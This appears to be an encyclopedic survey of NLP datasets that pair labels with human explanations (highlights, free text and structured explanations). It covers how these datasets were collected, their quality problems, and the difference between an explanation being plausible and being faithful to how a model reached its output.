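# Datasets of human explanations in natural language processing: free text, reasoning chains and graphs, and what they can test

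## What an explanation-annotated dataset is

An explanation-annotated dataset is a collection of language data in which each item has an input, a label that gives the correct answer, and an explanation of why the label is correct. Most datasets in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, contain only inputs and labels. An explanation may be a set of words marked in the input, a sentence someone wrote to explain the label, or something more formal, such as a chain of facts.

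Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The corresponding labels are "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". In one example, the premise describes a race dog running on a track, and the hypothesis describes it running around its yard. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation stored with it is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. Neither sentence mentions where race tracks are, so the annotator, who wrote the explanation, supplied that fact from general knowledge. Most readers would accept the explanation as a reason for the label, but it is not a proof, because "usually" allows exceptions.

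*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected explanations of this kind for the roughly 570,000 already labelled sentence pairs in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first marked the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote an explanation using those words. For a contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence. In the race dog example, "track" and "yard" would be enough.

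The same pair can therefore have an explanation in two forms. The marked words are a highlight, a subset of the input's words, phrases or sentences that someone has marked as the reason for the label. The sentence about race tracks is a free-text explanation, a written justification that need not use the words of the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of explanation datasets across NLP, adds a third form, structured explanations, which are in natural language but have to follow a prescribed form. Researchers often call a highlight an "extractive rationale" and a free-text explanation a "natural language explanation".

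For a structured explanation the review turns to QED, a set of reading-comprehension questions. One of them asks who sang the theme song of *From Russia with Love*. The accompanying passage is mostly about the film composer John Barry, but it also has the answer, Matt Monro. The explanation has three compulsory parts:

- the sentence that holds the answer, in which Lionel Bart composes the theme song and Matt Monro sings it;
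- a statement that "the theme song" in the passage and the longer phrase in the question refer to the same thing;
- a pattern with a slot in it, "X was composed by Lionel Bart of Oliver! fame and sung by ANSWER", which yields the name once the reader fills the slot.

A person writing freely would probably have written "the passage says that Monro sang it". The prescribed form requires the annotator to spell out the step from the question's wording to the passage's wording, so a reader can check that step separately. Some datasets fall between the three forms, but the race dog and theme song examples are clear cases.

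### Whose reasons the explanation gives

The explanation stored in the dataset, whatever its form, is called the gold explanation. Researchers use it as the reference against which they compare other explanations, though a different explanation could also be right.

The gold explanation is a justification of the label, written without reference to any model. Camburu and colleagues gave each worker the premise, the hypothesis and the label, and asked why the label holds. The labels came from SNLI, so the workers were justifying answers that other people had given. Wiegreffe and Marasović make explicit the assumption behind this, which is that the person explaining finds the label correct or at least likely.

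*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two things people want from an explanation of a model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people as a reason for the label. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

SNLI shows how plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a model given only the hypothesis still predicts the right label 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among the three labels. This is possible because the people who wrote the hypotheses tended to use certain words with certain labels. "Nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions, "animal" and "outdoors" mostly in entailments. Suppose a model answers "contradiction"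 for the race dog because of such a word in the hypothesis, and then produces the sentence about race tracks and yards. The sentence would be plausible but would misreport what the model did. A faithful explanation would name the word, which few readers would accept as a reason why the two sentences conflict.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider the more general case of a system in which a separate component, trained on human explanations, writes a textual explanation of the model's decision. This training rewards text that resembles what people write, but it does not guarantee that the text is faithful to the model's reasoning. In their example of the harm, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.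 Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case.

A gold explanation is a reasonable standard for judging plausibility, because a person has already offered it as a good reason. Whether it can also measure faithfulness is much less clear, because the person who wrote it had never seen the model.

### What researchers do with the explanations

Wiegreffe and Marasović find three uses for these datasets: as an extra training signal for predicting labels, as examples from which models learn to explain their predictions, and as a reference for scoring model-generated explanations.

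Models can get the right answers for bad reasons, which is the argument for using explanations as an extra training signal. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy, partly by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". If the training data also indicated which words matter, or why, the model might learn something closer to the task. Camburu and colleagues tested part of this idea by training a network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test examples, it earned 6.83 points out of 100 for correct explanations, with partial credit, while the same kind of network trained on labels got 66 labels right. For that network, at least, explanations were much harder than labels to produce from superficial cues.

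Adding explanations does not necessarily make a model better at predicting the labels. When the same researchers trained a model on both labels and explanations, its test accuracy was 83.96%, against 84.01% for the model trained on labels only, which is no difference given the variation between runs. Later work has tried other kinds of explanation and other ways of supplying them. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) examines whether classifiers learn from human highlights, using four existing datasets and two adapted for the study from other purposes. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) skips training and puts the explanations into the prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers. The explanations come from people, the model itself or another model. The paper also cites earlier evidence that human explanations sometimes fail to help and sometimes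 make performance worse, so the benefit has to be tested for each task.

Teaching a model to explain itself requires gold explanations as targets. The model of Camburu and colleagues turns the premise and the hypothesis into a list of numbers, from which one component predicts the label and another writes the explanation word by word. The quantity that training minimises is a weighted sum of the two components' errors:

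L_total = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the label counts relative to the explanation. This weight compensates for the explanation's much larger error, which adds up over all the words. The researchers chose α = 0.6 because it gave the best label accuracy. The model labeled 80 of 100 examples correctly, but the researchers graded only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 as correct.

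The component that writes the explanation receives the predicted label as its first word, so it learns to write an explanation that fits a label already chosen, much as the human annotators did. Camburu and colleagues also tried the reverse order, in which one network writes an explanation and a second network predicts the label from the explanation alone. This works because a network given only the gold explanation recovers the label 96.83% of the time. The share of correct explanations rose to 64.27% in the better of two versions, and label accuracy fell to 81.71%. They see this as a reason for more trust that a correct label has the right reasons behind it. That seems fair for the second network, which has only the explanation to work with, but the reverse order does not make it any clearer how the first network arrived at the explanation.

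These percentages come from small recurrent networks, an older design, and provide little evidence about current systems, but the datasets have remained more relevant. *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models* (2024) names e-SNLI, two sets of explained commonsense questions (CoS-E and ECQA) and one of explained judgements about whether statements make sense (ComVE) as the basis for much of the work on models that explain themselves. It also notes the concern that how a model generates an explanation is as opaque as how it generates the prediction.

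Scoring is the use most directly relevant to evaluation. A researcher uses any method to obtain a model's explanation for an input, then measures how closely it agrees with the gold one. The comparison is simple with highlights. If the human highlight in the race dog example is "track" and "yard", a method that picks out those two words scores well, while one that picks out "race" and "running" scores badly. The EvalxNLP toolkit comes with datasets for this purpose, including 2,000 film reviews in which annotators marked the phrases that justify a positive or negative label, and some 20,000 social media posts for hate-speech detection. Its documentation describes the result as alignment between model explanations and human understanding, which is plausibility in the terms used above.

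### How many such datasets there are

Wiegreffe and Marasović's 2021 review is still the most thorough count of these datasets. It covers only explanations of human decisions, so every item has an input, a label and a separate explanation of the label. It excludes datasets in which the only explanation is the answer itself. In one of these, the question is how to separate an egg yolk, and the answer is to squeeze a water bottle, press it against the yolk and release. The answer explains how to do the task, but an explanation of why it is right would have to add that the yolk needs pulling out and that suction provides the force. The review includes a collection of social media posts in which annotators labelled the remark "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women" as offensive and explained that it implies women are less qualified. That explanation accounts for the label and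 also states something about the world.

Within that scope, the review's tables have 65 entries: 24 for highlights, 27 for free-text explanations and 14 for structured ones. There are slightly fewer distinct datasets, because e-SNLI and CoS-E each appear under both highlights and free text, and some entries are successive versions of one dataset. People produced the explanations in at least 90% of the entries, including crowdworkers, students, experts and the researchers themselves. This percentage weights all entries equally, so a set of 200 film reviews counts as much as e-SNLI. All the datasets were in English except SCAT, which concerns translation.

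The two reviewers began with datasets they knew from their own research, added others as they came across them, and searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for "explain", "interpret", "explanation" and "rationale". They also took suggestions from the public through a website. A keyword search like this probably misses some highlight datasets, because researchers who work on fact-checking or medical claims tend to call the marked passages "evidence". Most of the work under review was no more than two years old at the time.

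The figures are five years old, and the website, which was meant to stay current, has gained few entries. A February 2026 copy of its *Structured Explanations* page lists one dataset that the review lacks, COPA-SSE, which has 9,747 explanations for 1,500 questions about cause and effect. No newer survey of the same breadth seems to have replaced the review. In August 2026, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* still referred readers to the review for an extensive overview.

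The 90% figure is the one most likely to be out of date. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance* (2025) keeps the division into highlights, free text and structured explanations, and still describes most datasets as written by human annotators. But *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) had already observed that researchers increasingly have language models write the explanations, usually to save money. For *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), which covers 18 datasets, the researchers considered human annotation too expensive at the scale they needed, so they had GPT-3.5 write explanations for up to 20,000 training examples per dataset. They kept only the explanations that led to the correct answer and used them to train LLaMA-2-7B. Explanations are therefore still accepted or rejected according to the label, and they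 still come from a person or model other than the one being trained.

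## How highlights, free text and structured explanations differ

The three forms are easiest to tell apart by what annotators may write. Annotators write nothing for a highlight and whatever they choose for free text. For a structured explanation, they write within limits set by the dataset's designers, who may prescribe the connecting phrases, the grammar of each sentence or how one step refers to another.

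Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, define a highlight for an input x = (x_1, …, x_L) of L words as a list of scores a = (a_1, …, a_L), one for each word. In practice, each score is usually 0 or 1. They define a free-text explanation as a list of words e = (e_1, …, e_M) of any length M. In the race dog example, a highlight can mark "track" and "yard" as important, but it cannot state that race tracks are not usually in yards. They conclude that a highlight cannot carry world knowledge or a causal mechanism.

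Highlights range from single words to whole paragraphs of a long document. Wiegreffe and Marasović list three properties that researchers look for in them. A highlight is compact if it is short and coherent, sufficient if the marked text alone is enough to predict the label, and comprehensive if it includes all the evidence, so that the remaining text no longer supports the label. In one of their examples, a review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and ends with the reviewer refusing to "waste any more words on it". Marking "extraordinarily horrendous" is sufficient for the label "negative" but not comprehensive, because the rest of the sentence is still plainly negative. They regard an insufficient highlight as invalid, but one that is not comprehensive can still be a good explanation.

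Free text can supply what the marked words leave out. Camburu and colleagues checked that the e-SNLI workers also used words the workers had not highlighted, reasoning that a correct explanation has to state a link between the keywords. But free text also varies widely. Each pair in the e-SNLI validation set has three explanations, and Abzianidze (2023) found in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* that the longest averages about 18 tokens (roughly, words) and the shortest about 9. Two workers can give the same reason in sentences that share few words, so a program has trouble telling whether their explanations agree.

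Structured explanations are easier to compare because the important parts are in known places. They have no common definition, and their constraints differ between datasets. In R4C, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions with explanations, every step has to be a simple subject-verb-object sentence. Qinyuan Ye and colleagues (2020) had annotators quote phrases that occur in both the question and the passage, and connect them with expressions from a short list.

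However, structured explanations break reasoning down only to a certain level. Abzianidze takes an example from the RuleTaker datasets, which consist of artificial reasoning problems. One fact is that the cat likes the rabbit, and one rule is that whoever likes the bald eagle does not like the rabbit. It follows that the cat does not like the bald eagle. A proof in these datasets identifies the fact and the rule but does not show how they combine. Here the rule has to be applied backwards, which people tend to find difficult. He makes the same complaint about entailment trees, in which each statement follows from those directly below it. Every step in such a tree is a small inference problem labeled "entailment", with no explanation.

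### Where highlighting runs out

Some labels are correct because the input lacks something, which an annotator cannot highlight. For the WikiAttack dataset, 40 undergraduates highlighted the passages of online comments that they considered personal attacks. A comment labeled "no personal attack" has no such passage. A student could highlight the whole comment, which would be sufficient because the label depends on every part being free of attacks, but the highlight would not be compact and a reader would learn nothing from it.

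An excerpt can sometimes show that something is absent. Mucahid Kutlu and colleagues (2020) had workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and paste in two or three sentences to support each judgement. If a page was irrelevant, workers were instructed to choose text showing that it had nothing to do with the query. This can work because a paragraph about gardening is decent evidence that a page will not help with a tax return, but no passage in a harmless comment gives similar evidence that the comment is harmless.

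Neutral inference pairs are closer to the harmless comment. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a dark-haired woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The label is "neutral" because the premise leaves open how the two are related. For neutral pairs, workers could highlight words only in the hypothesis, and the natural choices, "mother" and "daughter", do not on their own suggest "neutral" rather than "entailment". The free-text explanation gives the reason for the label: "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

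Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that the highlights for neutral e-SNLI pairs were only a step towards the free text, and only the free text justifies the label. They advise researchers to avoid human highlights with low sufficiency, and to ask first whether highlighting can explain a label. They were most concerned about neutral e-SNLI pairs and no-attack comments, based on measurements that Samuel Carton and colleagues published in 2020.

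Structured datasets can also lack explanations for neutral examples. Abzianidze notes that the version of RuleTaker with a neutral label has no proofs for it. FEVER, a large set of claims to check against Wikipedia, likewise has no evidence for claims labelled "not enough info". A proof shows that a conclusion follows, and these labels mean that none does. Abzianidze proposes building explanations from the search for a counterexample, a situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false, but he does not provide a dataset of them. A neutral pair could then have an explanation, for instance that the woman might be a babysitter.

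### Cases on the border

The online catalogue that accompanies Wiegreffe and Marasović's review lists COPA-SSE under both structured explanations and free text. Its *Structured Explanations* page describes the format as "not very rigid". The questions in COPA-SSE ask for the more plausible cause or effect of a short statement, such as a team losing a game. For *COPA-SSE*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022) gave workers a form with two text boxes and a menu of relations from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. A worker might type "an apple" in one box and "fruit" in the other, and choose "is a" from the menu.

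The researchers wanted more control than free text gives, without the gaps of a fixed graph. For example, in one question a flashlight is dead, and the effect is that someone replaces the batteries. One researcher searched ConceptNet by hand and found no meaningful path from "battery" to "replace".

Because the boxes accept any text, an explanation can look just like a free sentence. One worker explained the lost game with "Their best player being injured causes the team to lose." Another used four statements, starting with the game being teamwork. About 61% of the explanations are a single statement, and the statements in longer ones don't have to share a phrase, so they may not form a chain. *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation* (2023) still treats COPA-SSE as a graph-writing task, but notes that its explanations, unlike those in the similar dataset ExplaGraphs,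 do not have to be directed acyclic graphs (graphs of arrows with no loops). COPA-SSE's annotation format is structured, since every statement needs a relation from the menu. But Brassard and colleagues also released a version in plain sentences, and anyone who trains a model on that version is using COPA-SSE as free text.

*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduces StrategyQA, a dataset of 2,780 yes/no questions. Each comes with evidence and reasoning steps, which are themselves questions. To decide whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery, a reader finds out what kind of battery it is, then what it is made of, then "the melting point of #2", where "#2" stands for the answer to step 2, and finally whether a microwave gets that hot. For steps that need a fact, the evidence is Wikipedia paragraphs that contain it.

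The catalogue describes StrategyQA as "reasoning steps with highlights", but its evidence paragraphs are not strictly highlights, because the input is only the question and workers searched for the paragraphs elsewhere. Workers also agreed less on the paragraphs than on the steps. When different workers matched evidence to the same step, their selections had an average overlap of 0.43, where 1 means identical sets. When two workers broke down the same question, they followed the same line of reasoning in 44 of 50 cases. Each step except the last has to feed into a later one, so StrategyQA is a structured dataset with evidence added.

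Wiegreffe and Marasović also count TriggerNER as structured, but it fits better among the highlights. Its task is named entity recognition, which means finding names in a text and classifying what they refer to. To build the dataset, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) replaced each name with its type and had annotators mark groups of words that help people recognise it. For a restaurant called Rumble Fish, "had … lunch at" is one group and "where the food" is another. In the researchers' notation, {2, 5, 6} → 7 means that words 2, 5 and 6 of the sentence form a group for the name starting at word 7. The dataset has 14,708 groups for about 7,100 names.

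The grouping adds information, because an ordinary highlight would merge the two cues into one set of six words. But the annotators wrote nothing themselves, so the dataset cannot record why having lunch somewhere suggests a restaurant. *AutoTriggER* (2021), a later paper on extracting such groups automatically, also describes them as an extension of extractive rationales, another name for highlights.

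Free-text datasets have the reverse problem, because people who can write anything often reuse the same phrasing. For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues filtered out explanations that followed stock patterns such as "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]". According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, the remaining explanations still largely follow 28 patterns, such as "X is another form of Y", each belonging to one label. An explanation that follows a pattern can still be informative. "Child does not imply daughter" has a fixed frame, but its two nouns give the reason. Informative and uninformative explanations can be hard to separate, though. The filter was meant to remove "[entire premise] implies [entire hypothesis]", yet one of the examples in the e-SNLI paper is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it", which repeats nearly all of the premise and hypothesis.

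Wiegreffe and Marasović take the remaining patterns as a sign that explanations of inference are naturally structured. They recommend that researchers first study how people explain a task, then build any structure they find into the instructions. The e-SNLI explanations are still free text, because the workers did not have to follow these patterns.

Some annotations were collected for another purpose and only later used as explanations. The workers who wrote the questions in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, also gave the numbers of the sentences needed for each answer, so that the researchers could check that every question required more than one sentence. Those sentences now serve fairly well as highlights, because asking for the sentences needed for an answer is close to asking for a sufficient set. Highlights from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank are less suitable. Crowdworkers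 rated the sentiment of phrases from film reviews, and researchers obtain a highlight by merging the phrases whose rating matches the label of the whole review. Nobody chose those phrases as reasons for the label, so a highlight can include a passing compliment as well as the remark that decides the verdict.

### What the explanation conveys

Tan (2022), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, divides explanations by content into three categories adapted from psychology. A proximal mechanism explains, usually only partly, how to infer the label from the input. Evidence is the relevant part of the input. A procedure is a rule or a series of steps that someone can follow directly.

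Tan illustrates evidence and mechanism with a claim from FEVER that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. Sentence 1 of the accompanying text introduces the album. Sentence 2 refers to it only as "It" and gives its release date as July 1, 1997. The label is "supports", and the evidence is sentences 1 and 2. FEVER does not contain the mechanism, so Tan wrote his own explanation that "It" refers to *No Way Out* and the date modifies "release", so the album came out in 1997.

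In Tan's example of a procedure, the task is to decide whether two people are married, given a sentence about Tom Brady "and his wife" Gisele Bündchen. The explanation is that "and his wife" appears between the two names. A programmer could turn this into a rule and run it on other sentences, which would be hard to do with the explanation about the album. The procedure leaves out why those words indicate a marriage, which any reader knows. He cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who observed that a person can know how to operate a cash machine without understanding how it works.

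Tan also claims that evidence alone is not an explanation. Someone who receives only the two sentence numbers knows where to look, but still has to work out that "It" means the album, and the label depends on that inference. He adds that such evidence matches no existing definition of explanation in psychology. Abzianidze makes a similar argument using a premise about drugs that slow down or halt Alzheimer's disease and the hypothesis that people treat the disease with drugs. The relevant words are easy to mark, but marking them doesn't show that slowing down a disease is a way of treating it. He thinks much of the explanation is still missing even with that relation added.

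The claim seems right for these examples, but the boundary is less sharp than it sounds. Tan concedes that his mechanism for the album is incomplete because it does not make clear that "1997" is a year. All these explanations leave something for the reader to supply, from almost nothing for "extraordinarily horrendous" to a considerable amount for the Alzheimer's pair.

The table below combines the two divisions. Tan made most of the placements, including those of BabbleLabble (the source of his marriage example) and WorldTree (a set of science questions whose explanations are linked facts). The rest apply his definitions to material he did not sort this way: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, TriggerNER, COPA-SSE, and StrategyQA's paragraphs, which have a separate entry.

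| Form | Evidence | Proximal mechanism | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | FEVER, WikiAttack, MultiRC, Stanford Sentiment Treebank, TriggerNER | – | – |
| Free text | – | e-SNLI, CoS-E | BabbleLabble |
| Structured | StrategyQA (paragraphs) | WorldTree, R4C, COPA-SSE | StrategyQA (steps), QED |

Highlights occupy a single cell because marking words cannot show how they lead to the label. The other placements are more debatable. QED could also go under mechanism, because its explanation of the theme song question includes the statement that two phrases refer to the same song, the same kind of link that Tan makes between "It" and the album. Tan admits that the difference can be subtle in question answering, and he counts an explanation as a procedure if it is meant to give explicit step-by-step guidance.

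The table also classifies whole datasets, so an individual explanation may not fit its column's description. One e-SNLI explanation for a pair about men at a gay pride festival is "The men are attending the festival", which repeats the hypothesis and contains no mechanism.

### The question annotators answer

Explanations with the same form and the same kind of content can still answer different questions. The question "Why does this input have this label?" is too open-ended to produce usable explanations, so researchers often give annotators a more concrete instruction, which Tan calls a proxy question.

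Two sets of highlights for the sentiment of reviews were collected with different instructions. Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko (2007) asked for "the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the movie", or not to see it if the review was negative. Their annotators did not have to mark everything and could skim the plot summary. Cansu Sen and colleagues (2020) asked for "ALL words that reflect this sentiment". If a review says "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste more words, an annotator following the 2007 instruction could mark only those two words, while one following the 2020 instruction should probably also mark the refusal. A model that marks both passages would then match the longer highlight but appear to mark too much when compared with the shorter one.

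The instructions also differ in what the marked words are supposed to do. "Take your children" would tell someone to see a film, but it contains no obviously positive word. Neither instruction captures how the reviewer weighs good points against bad ones. When a review contains both, its label depends on which outweighs the other, but the annotators in both studies marked only the words that supported the label.

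Proxy questions vary just as much in other datasets. The annotators of SciFact, a set of scientific claims, had to remove any redundant sentence from the evidence, which is nearly the opposite of marking "ALL" the words. The workers who explained the offensive social media posts described earlier had to say which stereotype or characteristic of a group a post referred to or implied, rather than why it was offensive. This is why the explanation of the remark about lowering standards reads as a statement about women.

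Researchers do not always publish the exact wording of the instructions they gave annotators. Tan examined 18 papers that collected free-text mechanisms and could not determine the exact question in 8 of them, nor in 3 of the 5 that collected procedures. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that papers on highlights typically summarise the instructions, describing the marked words as "essential", "useful" or "relevant" for the label. They ask dataset creators to publish the instructions verbatim or provide the annotation interface, because a summary is often too vague to show whether annotators were supposed to mark all the evidence or only enough to support the label. They give the example of FEVER, whose highlights one group of researchers judged comprehensive and another did not.

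## How free-text explanations are collected

The content of a free-text explanation depends on the instructions, who writes it, what the writer knows about the label, and whether anyone checks the result. In most datasets, crowdworkers explain a label that someone else chose. Some researchers have instead copied explanations from websites, generated them with models, or merged existing datasets. A few have had people judge the explanations before accepting them.

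### Crowdworkers explaining a given label

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each worker saw a question, the choices and the correct answer, highlighted words in the question, and then answered "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" Here "predicted output" refers to the correct answer supplied with the dataset, not to a prediction. One question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The answer is "have fun", and the worker's explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

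The researchers collected only one explanation per question, so they could not check it against another. Instead, the web form blocked a submission if the worker had highlighted nothing, written fewer than four words, or only copied part of the question or an answer choice. The researchers later deleted explanations that merely said the answer was the only correct or obvious option, and collected replacements.

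These checks missed many bad explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that 529 of the 10,962 explanations in version 1.11 of CoS-E are the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys", probably all from one person. That sentence has four words, the minimum. "Health complications" occurs 134 times, once to explain why a printer is the thing people fill with ink. It has only two words, so the length check cannot have worked for every submission. Variants of "this word is the most relevant" occur 522 times, and all three together make up about 11% of the dataset.

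The sensible explanations are limited in a different way, because their writers knew the answer. In version 1.0, 58% of the explanations contain it. Rajani and colleagues trained a classifier that answered 63.8% of the questions correctly without explanations. Accuracy was 89.8% when they added the human explanation to each question, and 84.5% with the explanation alone. They call this comparison unfair because the writers knew the answer. When they used the explanations only in training, accuracy rose to just 65.5%.

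The e-SNLI workers also highlighted words before writing, but their instructions were stricter. Camburu and colleagues wanted explanations that make sense on their own, so they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". For entailment, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise does not already contain, while for neutral and contradiction they needed to give only one reason.

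The researchers graded 1,000 explanations and reported an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral pairs. Entailment was highest partly because workers had an incentive to write little and often justified only part of the entailment. The three labels are about equally common in SNLI, and their rates average about 12%, so the reported overall rate looks too low.

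Camburu and colleagues report that 6,325 workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each for e-SNLI. That would make 5.4 million explanations, but the dataset has only about 0.6 million. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite the average of 860 as a sign that the explanations came from too small a group of people. They refer to earlier evidence that models can learn individual annotators' habits when there is only one annotator for every 100 to 1,000 examples. If the number of workers is right, the average is just under 100, and e-SNLI has much less of this problem than their review suggests.

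### The same questions with new instructions

Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, collected new explanations for the same 10,962 questions. Their dataset, ECQA, shows how much depends on what annotators have to do. One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The choices are "outside", "park", "roof", "tree" and "air", and the correct answer is "air". The two datasets explain it as follows, with the ECQA text in paraphrase:

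- CoS-E: "A frisbee floats on air."
- ECQA: A frisbee is a concave plastic disc that people skim through the air in an outdoor game, so during play it is most likely in the air. It can be outside or in a park at any time, and it ends up in the other places only after play.

Aggarwal and colleagues wanted each explanation to include every fact the reader needs, rule out the wrong choices, avoid redundancy and read as connected prose. Annotators therefore first listed simple facts, at least one per choice. The researchers call facts that support the right answer positive properties and facts that count against a wrong answer negative properties. The annotators then turned the list into a paragraph. They worked for a private firm, where a separate team checked the results. One annotator handled all the questions about a given concept so that the facts would not conflict.

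ECQA explanations average about 50 words, compared with 7 for CoS-E. Three judges compared the two datasets' explanations for 100 questions. On average, they preferred ECQA overall in 92% of cases and CoS-E in 0.3%, and considered both bad in 7%. The comparison somewhat favours ECQA because the judges also scored how well each explanation ruled out the wrong choices, which the CoS-E workers were not asked to do. But the judges also rated ECQA better at avoiding redundancy in 76% of cases, despite its longer explanations.

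Ruling out wrong answers was harder than supporting the right one. When judges rated the facts on their own, the positive properties got the top score in 83% of samples and the negative ones in 67%. The reason may be that annotators sometimes had to argue against choices that are also true, as in the frisbee question. A frisbee in play is usually outside as well as in the air, and often in a park. It can also be in those places at other times, but that does not make them wrong answers. Annotators marked 32 questions in the dataset as ambiguous but still had to explain the official answer.

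E-KAR, one of the few free-text datasets in a language other than English, explains wrong choices as well as right ones. Jiangjie Chen and colleagues (2022) built it from analogy problems in Chinese civil service exams. Each problem has five explanations, one for the relation in the question and one for each of the four choices. The Chinese version has 1,655 problems. The English version has 1,251 and is a translation, so its explanations were first written in Chinese about Chinese words.

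### Explanations taken from the web

Fact-checkers already publish reasons for their verdicts, so researchers can collect explanations without asking anyone to write them. For LIAR-PLUS, Tariq Alhindi, Savvas Petridis and Smaranda Muresan (2018) used the concluding paragraphs of fact-checking articles as explanations for 12,836 claims. These explanations are longer than those in most free-text datasets, which have a few sentences per item.

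Kotonya and Toni (2020) used a similar method in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* to build PubHealth, a dataset of 11,832 claims labelled "true", "false", "unproven" or "mixture". They scraped 39,301 claims from fact-checking websites, a site that reviews health journalism, and the news agencies AP and Reuters. They then used a list of about 7,000 health terms to remove claims on other subjects. One claim labelled "false" is that watching *Peppa Pig* for half an hour a day makes a child 56% more likely to develop autism. The explanation, that neither the Harvard study behind the claim nor its supposed author exists, is a good reason for the label.

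News stories do not come with verdicts, so for PubHealth, Kotonya and Toni assumed that AP and Reuters headlines were true and used each story's summary as the explanation. One headline reports that families told US lawmakers about deaths from heparin, a blood thinner. Its "explanation" is that a man who said he had lost his wife and son to contaminated heparin urged lawmakers to protect patients. This adds detail but gives no reason to believe the headline. The two agencies supply 4,103 claims, about a third of the dataset and two thirds of the claims labelled "true". A model trained on PubHealth could therefore learn to explain true claims with a news summary and false ones with an argument.

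Kotonya and Toni acknowledge that they did not control for the purpose of the texts they used as explanations in PubHealth. Later researchers have not always noted this limitation. *Tell Me Why* (2024), which has language models write explanations using PubHealth, describes the texts simply as gold explanations by journalists. It also describes AVeriTeC, a set of more than 4,500 real claims fact-checked by 50 organisations. Each claim has a justification of how the evidence supports the verdict, so these texts all have the same purpose.

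The fact-checks have one advantage over crowdsourced explanations, because the journalist who writes the conclusion has usually investigated the claim and helped to reach the verdict, whereas the CoS-E workers had no part in choosing the answers. The text may still leave out reasons that mattered to the journalist, because it is written to convince and inform readers.

### Explanations generated or merged automatically

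Defeasible inference is a variant of natural language inference in which an additional sentence, the update, makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if someone is carrying an umbrella, it may be raining, but learning that they are also wearing sunglasses makes rain less likely. *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision* (2020) introduces e-δ-NLI, a dataset of explanations of why an update strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. The researchers collected candidate explanations automatically from several sources, then kept those that helped most in predicting the label.

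They ranked the candidate explanations by a natural language inference classifier's confidence in each label. The classifier's input was the premise and the update, followed by a candidate explanation and the hypothesis. Ideally they would have used a classifier trained on defeasible inference with explanations, but to train one they would have needed to know already which explanations were reliable. The final dataset has about 763,000 examples, or roughly eight explanations for each of some 92,000 cases.

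An explanation can pass this filter if its words push the classifier towards the right label, even if a person would find it false or irrelevant. Some candidates came with a predicted inference label, which the researchers ignored. If they had treated "entailment" as strengthening and "contradiction" as weakening, the labels would have been right 64% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Many of those candidates had probably argued for the wrong conclusion before the ranking.

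Merging datasets causes a different problem. The premises in SNLI were originally captions of photographs, so researchers created e-SNLI-VE by replacing each premise with its photograph and reusing the e-SNLI explanation. But the people who wrote the hypotheses had seen only the captions. A hypothesis that the caption leaves open may be clearly true or false in the photograph, which makes both the label and the explanation wrong. Virginie Do and colleagues (2020) collected new labels and explanations for the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, but the errors in the training set remained. Wiegreffe and Marasović consider the method cheap and inventive, but think that having people check even a small subset would have exposed the problem.

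### Templates

To find formulaic explanations in e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues compiled 56 templates. They filled each template with the premise and hypothesis of a pair and measured its edit distance from the explanation, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other. Workers then replaced the explanations with a distance below 10, about 11% of the total.

A worker could get past the filter by shortening the sentences. The explanation quoted earlier about a man leaning over a pickup truck leaves out his orange vest, and that omission alone was probably enough to get it through. *NILE* (2020), a later system that trains on e-SNLI, drops every training example whose explanation contains the whole premise or hypothesis. This leaves about 532,000 examples and would not remove the pickup truck explanation.

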